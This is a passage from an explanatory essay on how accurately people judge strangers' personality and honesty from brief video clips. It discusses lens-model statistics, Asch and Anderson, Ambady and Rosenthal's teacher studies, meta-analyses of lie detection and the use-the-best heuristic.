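The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high *R*s and a low *C* that the judge adds up cues. A linear model can fit a judge who does nothing of the kind. Imagine one who gives a candidate 1 point for warmth if the candidate both smiles and looks at the interviewer, and 0 points otherwise. Smiling alone earns nothing, and neither does looking. Half of the candidates smile, half look at the interviewer, and the two are unrelated. The best weighted sum gives half a point to each cue and subtracts a quarter:

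| Candidate | Judge's rating | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither smiles nor looks | 0 | −.25 |
| Smiles only | 0 | .25 |
| Looks only | 0 | .25 |
| Smiles and looks | 1 | .75 |

The judge's rule is entirely configural and perfectly consistent, yet the ratings and the predictions correlate at .82, slightly above the average *R*s in the meta-analysis. A researcher who saw only this figure might wrongly report that the judge adds up smiles and eye contact quite consistently.

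*C* will reveal a configural rule like this one only if the rule is correct. It will be above zero if warm people really do tend to smile and look at the same time. If warmth depends on the two cues separately, *C* will be about zero, because nothing left over in the criterion will correlate with the judge's leftovers. To find out how a judge combines cues, a researcher should add the combination to the regression as a separate term, as in the earlier formula for warmth, and see whether it improves the prediction of the ratings. This takes many clips, and the researcher has to guess which combination to test.

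The standard method also gives each judge one fixed set of weights, but Brunswik thought that people switch between cues depending on which are available. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan estimating the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist can count floors or, if another building blocks the view, use the heights of neighbouring buildings. Similarly, someone judging a stranger may rely on the voice when the face is in shadow. A regression averages over these switches, so some of what it treats as inconsistency may be sensible adaptation.

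One alternative theory is that people don't add up cues, but decide by the single most valid cue that separates the options. Experiments that Scholten and colleagues describe found that most people did this only under narrow conditions, for example when looking up each cue had a cost. Otherwise, most people's choices fitted a strategy of weighting the cues and adding them up. People new to a task also tend to start with the cues that stand out, whether or not they are valid. This is a reason to be wary of a conspicuous gesture in a stranger's first few seconds on screen.

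### Asch, Anderson and the warm person

Psychologists were arguing about how people combine cues before they had the lens model equation. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read students a list of words describing a person: intelligent, skilful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Other students heard the same list with "cold" instead of "warm". Both groups then chose between pairs of opposite traits to describe the person. In the warm group, 91% chose "generous" over "ungenerous", compared with 8% in the cold group. Almost everyone in both groups thought the person was honest, so "warm" didn't improve the impression in every respect. When Asch used "polite" and "blunt" instead, the difference was much smaller.

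Asch concluded that people form an impression of a whole person rather than adding up traits, and that each trait takes part of its meaning from the rest. For example, an intelligent person may seem wise if they are also warm, but calculating if they are cold.

From the 1960s, Norman Anderson argued that a simple average could explain how people combine such words. In his model, each word has a fixed value *s* and a weight *w*. The judge also starts with an initial impression *s*₀, which has a weight of its own:

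*Impression* = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Suppose that all weights are 1 and that the judge starts from a neutral 5 on a ten-point scale. Two excellent traits, each worth 9, give an impression of 23/3, or about 7.7. If the judge then learns of two mildly good traits worth 6.5 each, the impression falls to 36/5, or 7.2. If people added the values instead of averaging them, the two milder traits would raise the impression. Anderson found that, as averaging predicts, people liked a person slightly less when a description included mildly favourable adjectives as well as very favourable ones.

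In Anderson's model, the judge never changes the meaning of a word. "Cold" lowers the average because it has a low value and perhaps a heavy weight, while the value of "intelligent" stays the same. Averaging can also explain much of Asch's result, particularly since people already believe that warm people are generous. The two theories are hard to tell apart. If students rate intelligence as less attractive in a cold person, Asch can say that the word's meaning has changed, and Anderson can say that dislike of the person has affected the rating.

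In lens model terms, Anderson's judge is linear when every person has the same set of cues, because his formula is then a weighted sum with fixed weights. A model of Asch's judge needs extra terms for combinations of cues, but a weighted sum may still fit this judge's ratings well, as the example of smiling and looking showed.

Asch's experiments have limited bearing on Kang and colleagues' claim. His students heard ready-made trait words, so they didn't have to notice any behaviour or work out what it meant. The person those words described didn't exist, so no impression could be accurate or inaccurate. The experiments make it plausible that people form whole impressions out of parts, but they can't show whether doing so makes people better or worse judges.

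### Funder's four stages

Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, which Kang and colleagues cite, describes four things that must happen before somebody can judge a trait correctly. In his chapter for W. W. Norton, he illustrates them with courage. A man who runs into a burning building and saves the family inside has done something *relevant* to the trait. The act must also be *available* to the judge, who has to be in a position to see it. She must *detect* it, which she may fail to do if she has broken her glasses. Finally, she must *utilize* it correctly by inferring that the man is brave.

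The judgement fails if any stage fails completely. The lens model describes a similar process but divides it differently. Relevance and availability affect the validity of the cues in a recording, and detection and utilization affect how the judge uses them. Funder's distinction between detection and utilization is useful because a low correlation between a cue and the ratings doesn't show whether the judges missed the cue or saw it and thought it unimportant.

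Relevance depends heavily on the situation. In Funder's example, extraverts and introverts behave very differently at a party, but on a bus nearly everyone just sits there. The judge can also affect the behaviour they see. Employees hide their mistakes from a boss who explodes at bad news, so the boss learns little about how they really work.

In *Looking at the same interaction and seeing something different*, Wall, Taylor and colleagues (2018) tested whether the task affects how accurately people judge personality. Twenty people each had a conversation to get to know one partner, then another with a second partner, and then negotiated with the second partner. Wall and colleagues expected the negotiation to bring out openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, because it calls for creative solutions and planning and can be tense. It did improve accuracy for conscientiousness, but it always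 came last and with a partner the person had already met, so longer acquaintance may also have helped. The sample was also very small.

The theory requires a cue to be relevant, but the cue can be any size. Running into a burning building is a very large cue, and Funder's evidence of conscientiousness, being on time for nearly every class over three semesters, is a pattern across many events.

The theory doesn't require the judge to be able to report the cue either. The judge in the fire example consciously notices the rescue, but Funder also allows for valid judgements based on configural aspects of the face that may be impossible to specify. The theory also leaves open how the judge should combine cues. Correct utilization could mean adding them up, or seeing that one cue changes the meaning of another.

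The theory gives Kang and colleagues some support. Its first stage is something the person *does*, so it emphasises behaviour, and a fixed feature such as jaw shape fits it rather awkwardly. It also implies that a judge who has detected nothing about a particular person can't be accurate about what sets that person apart. But it doesn't support the words "micro" or "not gestalt".

### What the coded behaviours show

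Funder and Carl Sneed tested these ideas on behaviour in *Behavioral Manifestations of Personality* (1993). They used films of 140 students in conversation, which coders had scored for 62 behaviours. They compared the behaviours that correlated with each trait, as rated by people who knew the students, with those that influenced strangers' judgements. For extraversion in particular, the strangers relied largely on behaviours that correlated with the trait.

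Most of the 62 behaviours were larger than micro-cues. Coders scored how well items such as "speaks in a loud voice" described the student over a whole conversation, which required an overall impression of the behaviour, though not of the person. With 140 people, a correlation of about .17 is statistically significant, and about three of the 62 behaviours would reach that level for each trait by chance alone. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single behaviour.

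In *Personality judgments based on physical appearance* (2009), Laura Naumann and colleagues took full-body photographs of people in a standard pose with a fixed expression, and again in whatever pose and expression the people chose. Observers rated ten traits from the pictures, and the researchers compared these ratings with a combination of self-reports and peer reports. Observers were accurate about extraversion, self-esteem and religiosity from the standard photographs, and about almost all of the ten traits from the spontaneous ones.

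The comparison suggests that posture and expression carry a lot of information, because they are what the standard pose removed. It doesn't prove this for each trait, since a correlation can be significant in one condition and just miss significance in the other even when the two differ little. The standard photographs also count against the idea that accuracy depends on small movements, because observers judged extraversion correctly from people standing still with a prescribed expression. Clothing style was among the valid cues, and it is not a behavioural micro-cue in the ordinary sense.

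Neuroticism shows how much a cue's validity depends on the situation. Strangers usually judge neuroticism badly, and Hirschmüller, Egloff and colleagues (2014) suspected that researchers had been filming people at the wrong moments. For *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance*, they filmed 50 people in a socially stressful situation and in three less stressful ones. Funder's chapter gives making a short speech on camera as an example of the stressful situation. A different group of strangers judged the clips from each situation. The criterion for accuracy was an average of self-reports and reports from people who knew the person.

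The strangers were significantly more accurate when they saw the stressful situation. Neurotic people both looked and sounded more nervous than others only in that situation, and the strangers' ratings followed both kinds of nervousness. A judge who watched for nervousness had much less evidence to use in the calmer situations. With 50 people, though, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be significant, so Hirschmüller and colleagues could have missed weaker links in the other three situations. "Looks nervous" is also a fairly broad description that could cover a stiff posture, restless hands or frequent glances at the floor, and the finding doesn't depend on any one of them.

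### Gaze and posture, trait by trait

In *Contributions of Nonverbal Cues to the Accurate Judgment of Personality Traits*, Breil, Osterholz and colleagues (2021) catalogue valid and used cues from such studies. They divide the cues into facial expressions, body language, paralanguage (how a voice sounds, apart from the words) and appearance. The cues range from single events, such as the nods and frowns that Ambady and Rosenthal counted in clips of teachers, to summaries such as "friendly" or "nervous".

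The evidence that posture reveals personality is strongest for extraversion. Extraverts tend to smile and to stand in an energetic, relaxed way, and people who see such a stance tend to infer extraversion. Extraverts may also look somewhat more at the person they are talking to, but this is only one of many signs, and strangers can judge extraversion without it.

A tense posture and averted eyes are plausible cues to neuroticism when the person is under social stress, but they may not be valid otherwise. For agreeableness, a friendly expression seems more promising than gaze or posture. Leaning in and looking at somebody can make a person appear warm, but people who do this for a few seconds may not be more agreeable in general. For conscientiousness and openness, clothes and grooming are at least as promising as any cue from the eyes. An upright posture might suggest self-discipline, but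 people also sit up straight because they are being interviewed.

A single glance away is an especially weak cue, because people look away for many reasons. Arthur Glenberg and colleagues found in 1998 that people look away more as questions get harder, and that doing so helps them remember the answer. A candidate who looks at the ceiling may be shy, or she may be trying to remember what year she changed jobs.

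Brevity makes the problem worse, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the time people spend looking away, averaged over many occasions, correlates at .30 with neuroticism. Suppose also that the time they spend looking away in one fifteen-second clip correlates at .30 with the time in another clip. If the difference between clips is random, looking away in one clip will correlate with neuroticism at only

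.30 × √.30 ≈ .16

The figures are assumptions, but any cue that varies from moment to moment loses validity in this way. A judge can recover some of that validity by watching for longer or by combining the glance with other cues that point to the same trait.

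## Comparing counted behaviours with whole impressions

A judge with a few seconds of video can watch for particular behaviours or go by an overall impression of the person. Kang and colleagues say that accuracy comes from particular behaviours, but the only collection of experiments they cite for this, Ambady and Rosenthal's 1992 meta-analysis, didn't compare the two ways of judging. Ambady and Rosenthal made that comparison a year later, in studies of teachers, and concluded in favour of the overall impression.

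### What the meta-analysis covered

Ambady and Rosenthal found 44 suitable studies of thin slices. Some of the studies shared subjects, so they combined those and ended up with 38 independent results. The average correlation between the ratings and the outcomes was .39. If half the people in a group are lying and the judges call half of them liars, a correlation of .39 means about 70 correct calls in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. (The paper compares the 70 with 30, but tossing a coin would do better than that.)

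Few of Ambady and Rosenthal's 38 results concerned personality traits. Sixteen concerned whether somebody was lying, and others concerned depression in patients, bias in teachers, and how the regular viewers of a television newscaster voted. None of the outcomes was a Big Five score, partly because Ambady and Rosenthal left out studies that used self-reports or peer ratings as the criterion. They thought that self-reports depend too much on how well people know themselves. This is a reasonable concern, but trait researchers rely mostly on those two criteria.

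Murphy and Hall add that correlations like these show whether a rating predicts something else, not whether the rating is right. For example, supervisors may think highly of therapists who sound warm on tape, but that doesn't prove the therapists are warm.

Longer clips didn't reliably produce better predictions:

| Total viewing time | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 7 | .33 |
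| 30 to 60 seconds | 7 | .44 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 16 | .39 |
| 2 to 3 minutes | 1 | .24 |
| 3 to 4 minutes | 3 | .39 |
| 4 to 5 minutes | 4 | .45 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because only four results come from the longest clips, so the meta-analysis could easily have missed a real gain. Murphy and Hall also point out that the comparison is between studies that differed in many ways besides clip length. A study of lies and a study of depressed patients might give different correlations even if the judges in both watched two-minute clips.

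Ambady and Rosenthal offered three tentative explanations for why judgements from such short clips are accurate. People may have evolved to recognise qualities that matter for survival, such as anger or dominance, almost at once. Judges may also rely on stereotypes that contain some truth, perhaps because people grow into what others expect of them. An adult with a baby face, for example, may end up behaving naively because everybody treats them as naive. Finally, judges who watch a clip don't have to keep up a conversation, and they have little time to reason their way out of an accurate first impression. Ambady and Rosenthal thought that all three explanations played some part and doubted that any one was enough.

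None of the explanations requires judges to integrate small cues. The stereotype explanation even describes a way of being accurate that Kang and colleagues would presumably call prejudice. *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate*, which covers 21,739 judgements made by users of a quiz app, provides newer evidence against the idea that reasoning gets in the way.

### Thirteen teachers, half a minute each

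The meta-analysis had left open whether judges were responding to specific behaviours or to good looks. Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) tested this in *Half a Minute* with videotapes of 13 graduate students teaching classes at a private university. They took three ten-second clips of each class, from near the beginning, the middle and near the end, all showing the teacher alone. Nine untrained female students watched the clips without sound and rated the teacher in each on 15 qualities, including warm, confident, honest and anxious. The sum of these ratings, with anxiety reversed, was the teacher's global score. Two other students counted smiles, nods, fidgets and other behaviours in the same clips. The criterion was the average rating the teacher's own students gave at the end of the semester.

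The global score correlated at .76 with the students' evaluations. Some single qualities correlated more strongly, such as optimistic (.84) and confident (.82), while honest correlated at only .32. Two judges also rated the teachers' looks from a still picture. Looks correlated at .32 with the evaluations, and controlling for them lowered the global score's correlation only slightly, to .74.

A second study repeated the procedure with 13 teachers at a private high school and eight judges, but used the principal's rating of each teacher as the criterion. The principal gave everyone a 4 or a 5 out of 5, so the ratings varied little. Even so, the global score correlated with them at .68.

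The counted behaviours mostly did worse than the whole impressions. The table shows how some of them correlated with the judges' global scores and with the criteria. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| | College: global score | College: student evaluations | School: global score | School: principal's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidgeting with hands | −.39 | −.70 | – | – |
| Fidgeting with an object | −.50 | −.56 | – | – |
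| Leaning forward | .02 | −.49 | – | – |
| Frowning | −.61 | −.46 | −.06 | −.14 |
| Looking down | −.11 | −.34 | – | – |
| Nodding | .37 | .38 | .21 | .25 |
| Smiling | .23 | .20 | .71 | .33 |
| Touching the head | −.06 | .12 | −.21 | −.49 |
| Walking about | – | – | .25 | .47 |
| **Global score** | | **.76** | | **.68** |

Only the two kinds of fidgeting correlated statistically significantly with the student evaluations, and no counted behaviour did with the principal's ratings. Leaning forward, which people often take as a sign of warmth, went with worse evaluations. Teachers who taught sitting down also got worse evaluations, but controlling for this only changed the correlation for leaning from −.49 to −.42.

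Ambady and Rosenthal concluded that accuracy was "strongly linked to gestalt, molar impressions" and not to specific behaviours. They thought judges interpret a smile as kind or condescending depending on what accompanies it. A judge can then recognise that somebody is being warm without being able to say which cues showed it.

Kang and colleagues cite the two psychologists for nearly the opposite claim. The disagreement is partly about words, since reading a smile in context is also a way of integrating cues. The substantive difference is that a judge in *Half a Minute* could be accurate without naming any cues, whereas Kang and colleagues would call the same judgement a prejudice.

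For a third study, an assistant cut the clips to five seconds and then to two, and 32 new judges rated them, eight for each set. With the college teachers, the correlation went from .76 for the ten-second clips to .44 for five seconds and .71 for two. With the school teachers, it fell from .68 to .47 and then .31. None of these differences was statistically significant, but 13 teachers are too few to show that length doesn't matter. Ambady and Rosenthal also averaged all six results and got .59, with a very small *p*-value, but their calculation treated the results as independent, although each teacher contributed to three of them.

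### How far the teacher studies support the conclusion

With 13 teachers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .36 to .92 for the global score's correlation of .76, and from about .24 to .90 for hand-fidgeting's .70 (ignoring the minus sign), so the studies can't show that the global score predicted better than this one behaviour. Even the gap between the global score (.76) and smiling (.20) narrowly misses significance (*p* ≈ .07) on the test Ambady and Rosenthal used to compare correlations for different clip lengths.

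The evidence is also too weak to conclude that fidgeting is what matters. Fidgeting had the strongest correlation of the twelve counted behaviours, but the strongest of twelve will often look impressive by chance. The correlation is no longer significant after a standard correction for testing twelve behaviours, and the paper gives no figure for the school teachers that could confirm it.

The comparison was also lopsided. Each college teacher's global score combined 405 ratings, from nine judges, three clips and 15 qualities. The figure for smiling combined six counts, from two coders and three clips. Ambady and Rosenthal compared the combined score with one behaviour at a time and never with several behaviours together. Suppose that *k* behaviours each correlate at *v* with the criterion and at *o* with one another. If we reverse the bad signs, such as fidgeting, and simply add everything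 up, the sum correlates with the criterion at

*kv* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*o*)

The average correlation among the counted behaviours (*o*) was .38 for the college teachers and .11 for the school teachers. If five behaviours each had a modest correlation of .40 with the criterion, their sum would correlate with it at .56 when *o* = .38 and at .75 when *o* = .11. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that several mediocre cues together can predict about as well as a global score.

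Weighting the behaviours by their importance might do better still, but there are too few data here to estimate the weights. With 12 counted behaviours and 13 teachers, a regression would fit the evaluations perfectly even if the counts were random numbers.

The .76 also belongs to the average of nine judges, which predicts better than a typical member of the group. The reliability of the global score was .85 for the nine judges together and .36 for one judge. We can estimate how well one judge would have done:

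.76 × √(.36 / .85) ≈ .49

The same calculation for the school teachers gives .44. Ambady and Rosenthal recommend combining several people's judgements rather than relying on one person's, as an interviewer does when she trusts her impression after half a minute.

The staff who chose the college teachers deliberately picked a wide range, from 42% to 92% on the evaluations, which makes correlations larger. If ordinary teachers' evaluations varied half as much, the same relationship would give a correlation of about .50 instead of .76. The correlations for counted behaviours would shrink too, so the wide range doesn't favour either counted behaviours or whole impressions.

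The criterion, on the other hand, probably does favour the global score, because a student evaluation is itself an overall impression of the teacher. The judges' 15 ratings mostly rose and fell together, with a single factor accounting for 71% of their variation, and much of the global score may therefore have been simple approval. One group's approval of a teacher's manner can be expected to predict another's. Ambady and Rosenthal suggested that future researchers also measure how much the students learn.

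A fairer comparison would need hundreds of people, as many coders as judges, and a criterion that isn't another impression. Researchers would set the weights for the counted behaviours using half of the people and test them on the rest. The teacher studies are good evidence that untrained people can learn something useful from a few silent seconds, but they don't show whether whole impressions are more accurate than a well-chosen set of cues.

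### Later tests of counts and ratings

Later studies have done little to settle the question either, because most of those that Murphy and Hall review test only one kind of measurement. In a 2019 project, researchers measured six behaviours, including smiling, nodding and gaze, and used them to predict 33 outcomes. In a 2020 project, raters gave overall impressions of people's behaviour. Both projects used five-minute interactions. In both, one minute generally predicted less well than the full five, but two minutes predicted about as well or nearly as well. Counts and overall ratings therefore seem to lose information at a similar rate as clips get shorter.

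Other researchers have tried to predict an overall impression. In one study of job interviews, features of applicants' speech, such as pauses, predicted how employable observers thought the applicants were. Countable behaviour can evidently explain part of an impression. But when the impression is the criterion, we can't use the study to test whether the impression or the count is closer to the truth.

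Murphy and Hall also warn that the success of coded cues depends heavily on which cues the researcher picks. When earlier research has identified informative cues, they can explain much of the judges' accuracy. The twelve behaviours in the teacher studies may have been the wrong ones, or too crude, since a count of smiles doesn't distinguish a kind smile from a condescending one.

For traits, the more informative later study is by Carney, Colvin and Hall, in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*. They showed 334 judges clips of students getting acquainted and compared the judges' ratings with an average of reports from the students themselves, their friends and their parents. They worked out each judge's accuracy separately and then averaged the results, so the figures describe a typical individual and not a panel:

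| Trait | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .41 | .52 | .55 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .26 | .34 | .39 |
| Neuroticism | .14 | .19 | .22 | .29 |
| Openness | .10 | .22 | .16 | .21 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .09 | .17 | .21 |

Here, longer clips did help. The upward trend was significant for extraversion and conscientiousness, and nearly significant for agreeableness. Accuracy for agreeableness, openness and neuroticism was low but better than chance after 20 seconds, which qualifies Funder's summary of the study, in which judges needed several minutes for these three traits.

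The scoring method may partly explain why clip length mattered here but not in the teacher studies. A longer clip gives each judge more evidence, which makes her rating less erratic. Averaging the ratings of eight or nine judges also evens out erratic ratings, so a longer clip improves a panel's average less than it improves a single judge's rating.

Accuracy also depended on where in the conversation the clip came from. Judges who saw five seconds from the first minute had almost no accuracy for extraversion (.02), but those who saw five seconds from the third minute reached .42. Carney and colleagues suggest that strangers are awkward at first and act more like themselves later. With clips of a full minute, the starting point made little difference.

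### When a slice represents the whole

Researchers who count behaviours in a short clip usually hope that the clip is typical of the whole recording. Murphy, Hall and colleagues tested this for six behaviours in *Reliability and Validity of Nonverbal Thin Slices in Social Interactions* (2015). They used recordings of strangers getting acquainted, mock and real job interviews, and medical students talking to an actor playing a patient. They divided the recordings into slices of 30 seconds or a minute and checked whether people who showed a lot of a behaviour in one slice also showed a lot of it in the others.

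Gaze was the most consistent, with a correlation of about .60 between slices. Nodding was less consistent, at about .40, but the correlation was similar in all four settings. Smiling was also fairly consistent. The consistency of gestures and self-touching varied a lot between settings, and that of speaking time was low in all of them, at about .25. This makes sense, because how much someone talks in a given half-minute depends on whose turn it is.

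A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of *n* slices together from the correlation *r* between single slices:

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A researcher would need three slices for gaze, six for nodding and twelve for speaking time to reach a reliability of .80. The formula also applies to judges, so nine mediocre judges can make a reliable panel.

The opening slice was the least representative in three of the four sets of recordings. Murphy and Hall also see some support for avoiding the very start of an interaction, but they stress that no slice length or position suits every behaviour. They cite a study of mothers playing with their deaf children in which three-minute slices misrepresented an 18-minute session. Overall ratings can be fairly stable from slice to slice. In a study of medical interviews, ratings of rapport from three separate minutes correlated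 at .60 to .82, although the raters may have remembered their earlier scores.

These figures describe how well part of a conversation represents the rest of it, which is easier than representing the person. The rough calculation for looking away assumed a correlation of .30 between two fifteen-second clips from different occasions. The result for gaze implies a correlation of about .43 between clips of that length from the same conversation, so a cue with a long-run validity of .30 would have a validity of about .20 in one clip, rather than .16. But a candidate who avoids the interviewer's eyes for a whole interview may look at her friends all evening, so even a clip that represents the interview perfectly could give the wrong idea of her.

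## Whether looking for cues makes a judge more accurate

Someone who agreed with Kang and colleagues might start judging strangers by watching for glances, nods and shifts of posture. Even if those cues carry information, watching for them might not make the judge more accurate, because she must also weight each cue and combine it with others. Suppose an interviewer wants to know how sociable a candidate is. She has to notice that he keeps asking her questions and give this the right weight, perhaps more than his broad smile. She then has to combine it with everything else she has seen, including his long silences, which suggest he is less sociable. Advice that helps her notice more can make her worse at weighting or combining what she notices.

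### Giving reasons and thinking harder

Some psychologists have suspected that looking for reasons makes judgements worse. Ambady and Rosenthal cite a 1991 paper by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, who had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The students' ratings correlated with trained tasters' rankings at .55 on average when they only tasted and rated the jams, but at .11 when they first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler thought the students had focused on reasons that were easy to put into words and changed their ratings to match. If so, the analysis led them to give weight to the wrong things.

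Ambady applied the idea to thin slices in *The Perils of Pondering* (2010). Judges who had to think of reasons before rating teachers from short clips were less accurate than judges who rated them straight away, but a distracting mental task did little harm. A judgement that stays accurate despite distraction probably doesn't depend on a careful search for cues. However, accuracy was measured against students' evaluations of the teachers, which are overall impressions too, so a judge who stops to analyse may agree less with the students without being less correct about the teacher.

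Later experiments haven't found that thinking generally makes judges less accurate. In the quiz-app experiment reported in *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate*, 380 users watched videos of strangers introducing themselves and answered questions about them, such as how much the person likes children on a scale from 1 to 10. In each round, the app randomly told users to answer with either their gut or their head. Users answered about 2.3 seconds faster when they went with their gut, but they were no more or less accurate. The estimate rules out a difference of more than about two percentage points in either direction. But users who were told to use their heads weren't told what to look for, and two extra seconds didn't give them much time to reflect.

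Careful thought may help people judge feelings. Ma-Kellams and Lerner, in *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?*, asked whether intuitive or systematic thinkers are better at inferring what others feel. In one experiment, as Danvers describes it, people wrote about a time when either intuition or careful thinking had served them well. They then held mock interviews and rated their own and their partner's mood. Those who had written about careful thinking were more accurate.

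For traits, Biesanz and Human found the trade-off their model predicted. When they asked judges to be accurate, the judges' ratings came closer to what was distinctive about each person but moved away from the average profile.

A few seconds of video may also leave little time for a deliberate search. Vinokic, Begrich and colleagues (2025), in *The Underlying Cognitive Processes of Thin Slices Judgments on Teaching Quality*, collected verbal reports from people who rated teaching. Those who saw 30-second clips seemed to judge quickly and by association, and tended to stick to their first impression. Those who saw ten-minute videos also reflected, which may have led them to revise theirs. But verbal reports only cover what raters can put into words.

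### What gives a liar away

Lie detection is the best-studied test of small cues. Its criterion is unusually good because in most experiments the researcher tells people whether to lie, and so knows what was true without relying on a questionnaire. But a lie is an act, not a trait, so the results don't carry over directly to personality.

People are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

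One possible explanation is that judges look for the wrong things. Another is that there is little to see. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations with the lens model. For the validity of cues, they used a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no connection with lying. Hartwig and Bond then collected studies of how the cues related to judges' verdicts. These are some of their averages:

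| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Looking away | .05 | .28 |
| Shifts of posture | .02 | .09 |
| Nodding | .01 | −.01 |
| Smiling | .00 | −.02 |
| Plausibility of the story | −.11 | −.47 |
| Amount of detail | −.20 | −.37 |

Gaze and posture, Kang and colleagues' examples of micro-cues, are almost useless for detecting lies. Liars tend to have a higher-pitched voice and wider pupils, but the amount of detail in what they say is a better guide than any of the small movements in the table.

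The judges' weights were better than their results suggest. Across 57 cues, the correlation with lying and the correlation with the verdict rose and fell together (*r* = .59). Hartwig and Bond also estimated the terms of the lens model equation from studies that had used several cues at once:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The judges' accuracy (.21) is the product of how well the cues predict lying (.36), how well the cues predict the verdicts (.63) and how closely the two sets of weights match (.93). If the judges weighted the cues perfectly, their accuracy would rise only to .23. If they applied their current weights with perfect consistency, it would rise to .33. A judge who did both could reach no more than .36 using these cues.

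Hartwig and Bond worked out the .93 from the other three figures, assuming that judges pick up nothing valid beyond the weighted sum of the cues (a *C* of zero). If *C* is slightly above zero, as it is in other kinds of judgement, the match falls to between .73 and .86. The judges' weights would then matter more, but the shortage of valid cues would still be the main problem.

Judges apparently use better cues than the ones they name. Hartwig and Bond describe a survey of 58 countries in which looking away was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. Yet 30 of the 66 cues they examined were more strongly related to people's actual verdicts than looking away was. The strongest was an impression that the speaker was incompetent, with a correlation of .59. This makes it harder to define prejudice by the cues a judge cites.

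### Training people to see micro-expressions

Courses that teach people to spot split-second micro-expressions are based on the idea that ordinary judges may miss valid cues because the cues are too quick for them. Since these courses mostly train people to notice the expressions, they can improve lie detection only if liars make them often enough, and more often than honest people do.

Micro-expressions seem to be rare. In a 2008 study, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke examined 697 emotional expressions frame by frame, some genuine and some faked or masked, and found micro-expressions in about 2% of them. Even a judge who could spot every micro-expression would usually have none to use.

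In *A Test of the Micro-Expressions Training Tool* (2019), Sarah Jordan and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to take this well-known course, a bogus course or no course. Each person then judged whether the speakers in five videos were lying. The trained group did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Each group made only about 150 judgements, so the experiment could have missed a gain of several percentage points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

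*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014), a meta-analysis of 144 groups of speakers, including some suspects in criminal investigations, found that coded behaviour predicted lying about equally well whether the speakers had a strong motive to be believed (*R* = .55) or no special motive (.54). Strong emotion made no significant difference either. These results count against the objection that students in a laboratory have little to hide and that real feelings leak out only when the stakes are high. Innocent suspects also fear being disbelieved, so fear may not distinguish liars from honest people. However, the analysis covers only the behaviours that researchers chose to code, so feelings may still leak out in ways nobody measured.

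### Combining many cues by formula

In 2014, Hartwig and Bond mainly asked how much better the cues work together than separately. For each group of speakers, researchers had used a formula to predict lying from at least two cues, and in one case from 255. The average correlation between the predictions and the truth was .52. A formula fitted to one set of statements partly fits chance patterns in them, so Hartwig and Bond also estimated how well the formulas would work on new statements. The estimated correlation was .42, or about 68% correct.

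This is much better than the 54% that people manage, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. The researchers already knew who had lied when they fitted the formula, while an ordinary judge meets one stranger and doesn't have that information.

Combining cues also helped only modestly. In the studies that reported it, the best single cue had an average correlation of .43 with lying, compared with .52 for all the cues together. Hindsight inflates both figures, since the researchers identified the best cue after seeing the results. Formulas with many cues did no better than formulas with few. It made no significant difference whether the cues came from the face and body, the voice, the words or a general impression such as nervousness.

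### One good cue

If most cues are nearly worthless, a judge might do better to ignore them. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in nine studies in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. They told some people to rate only how detailed a statement was or, in some studies, how verifiable it was. They chose these cues because earlier research had found them among the most valid. Others judged honesty directly and could use any cue they liked.

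In the second and third studies, 338 people read students' accounts of what they had been doing on campus. Some students had been there on ordinary business, while others were hiding that they had just staged the theft of an exam. Verschuere and colleagues averaged the ratings of each account, found the best cut-off between lies and truths in one study and applied it to the other. Ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% of the accounts correctly, and ratings of how checkable they were classified 69% to 70%. Direct judgements of honesty classified 50% to 52% correctly, although the judges could earn money for accuracy.

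Four interviewers also used the rule on the spot. They scored each person's answers for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anybody who scored 6 or more. They judged 79% of the 44 people correctly, though with so few people the true rate could easily be as low as 65%.

These comparisons don't show whether the free judges failed because they used too many cues or because they used bad ones. The last two studies are more informative. One group rated only detail before deciding whether each statement was true. Another rated detail, the emotion in the statement, unexpected complications in the story, and admissions of having forgotten something.

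| | Detail only | Detail and three more cues |
|---|---|---|
| Study 8 (146 people) | 58.9% correct | 54.3% correct |
| Study 9 (405 people) | 66.4% correct | 59.1% correct |

Both groups had the best cue, but the group with more information did worse. According to Zickfeld and Elbæk's *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, the detail-only group in Study 9 also had an explicit rule for deciding. If the other group had none, the rule may explain part of the difference in that study.

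Verschuere and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people scored statements on 11 cues before deciding whether each was a lie. The judges correctly scored the true statements as more detailed, but they lost the benefit of this valid cue when they combined it with the ten others, and their final decisions were no better than chance.

A little arithmetic shows how extra cues can do harm even when every one of them is valid. Suppose that the best cue correlates at .20 with lying, three others correlate at .05, and none of the four are related to one another. If the judge gives all four equal weight, their sum correlates with lying at

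(.20 + 3 × .05) / √4 = .175

That is worse than using the best cue alone. Ideal weights would give

√(.20² + 3 × .05²) ≈ .22

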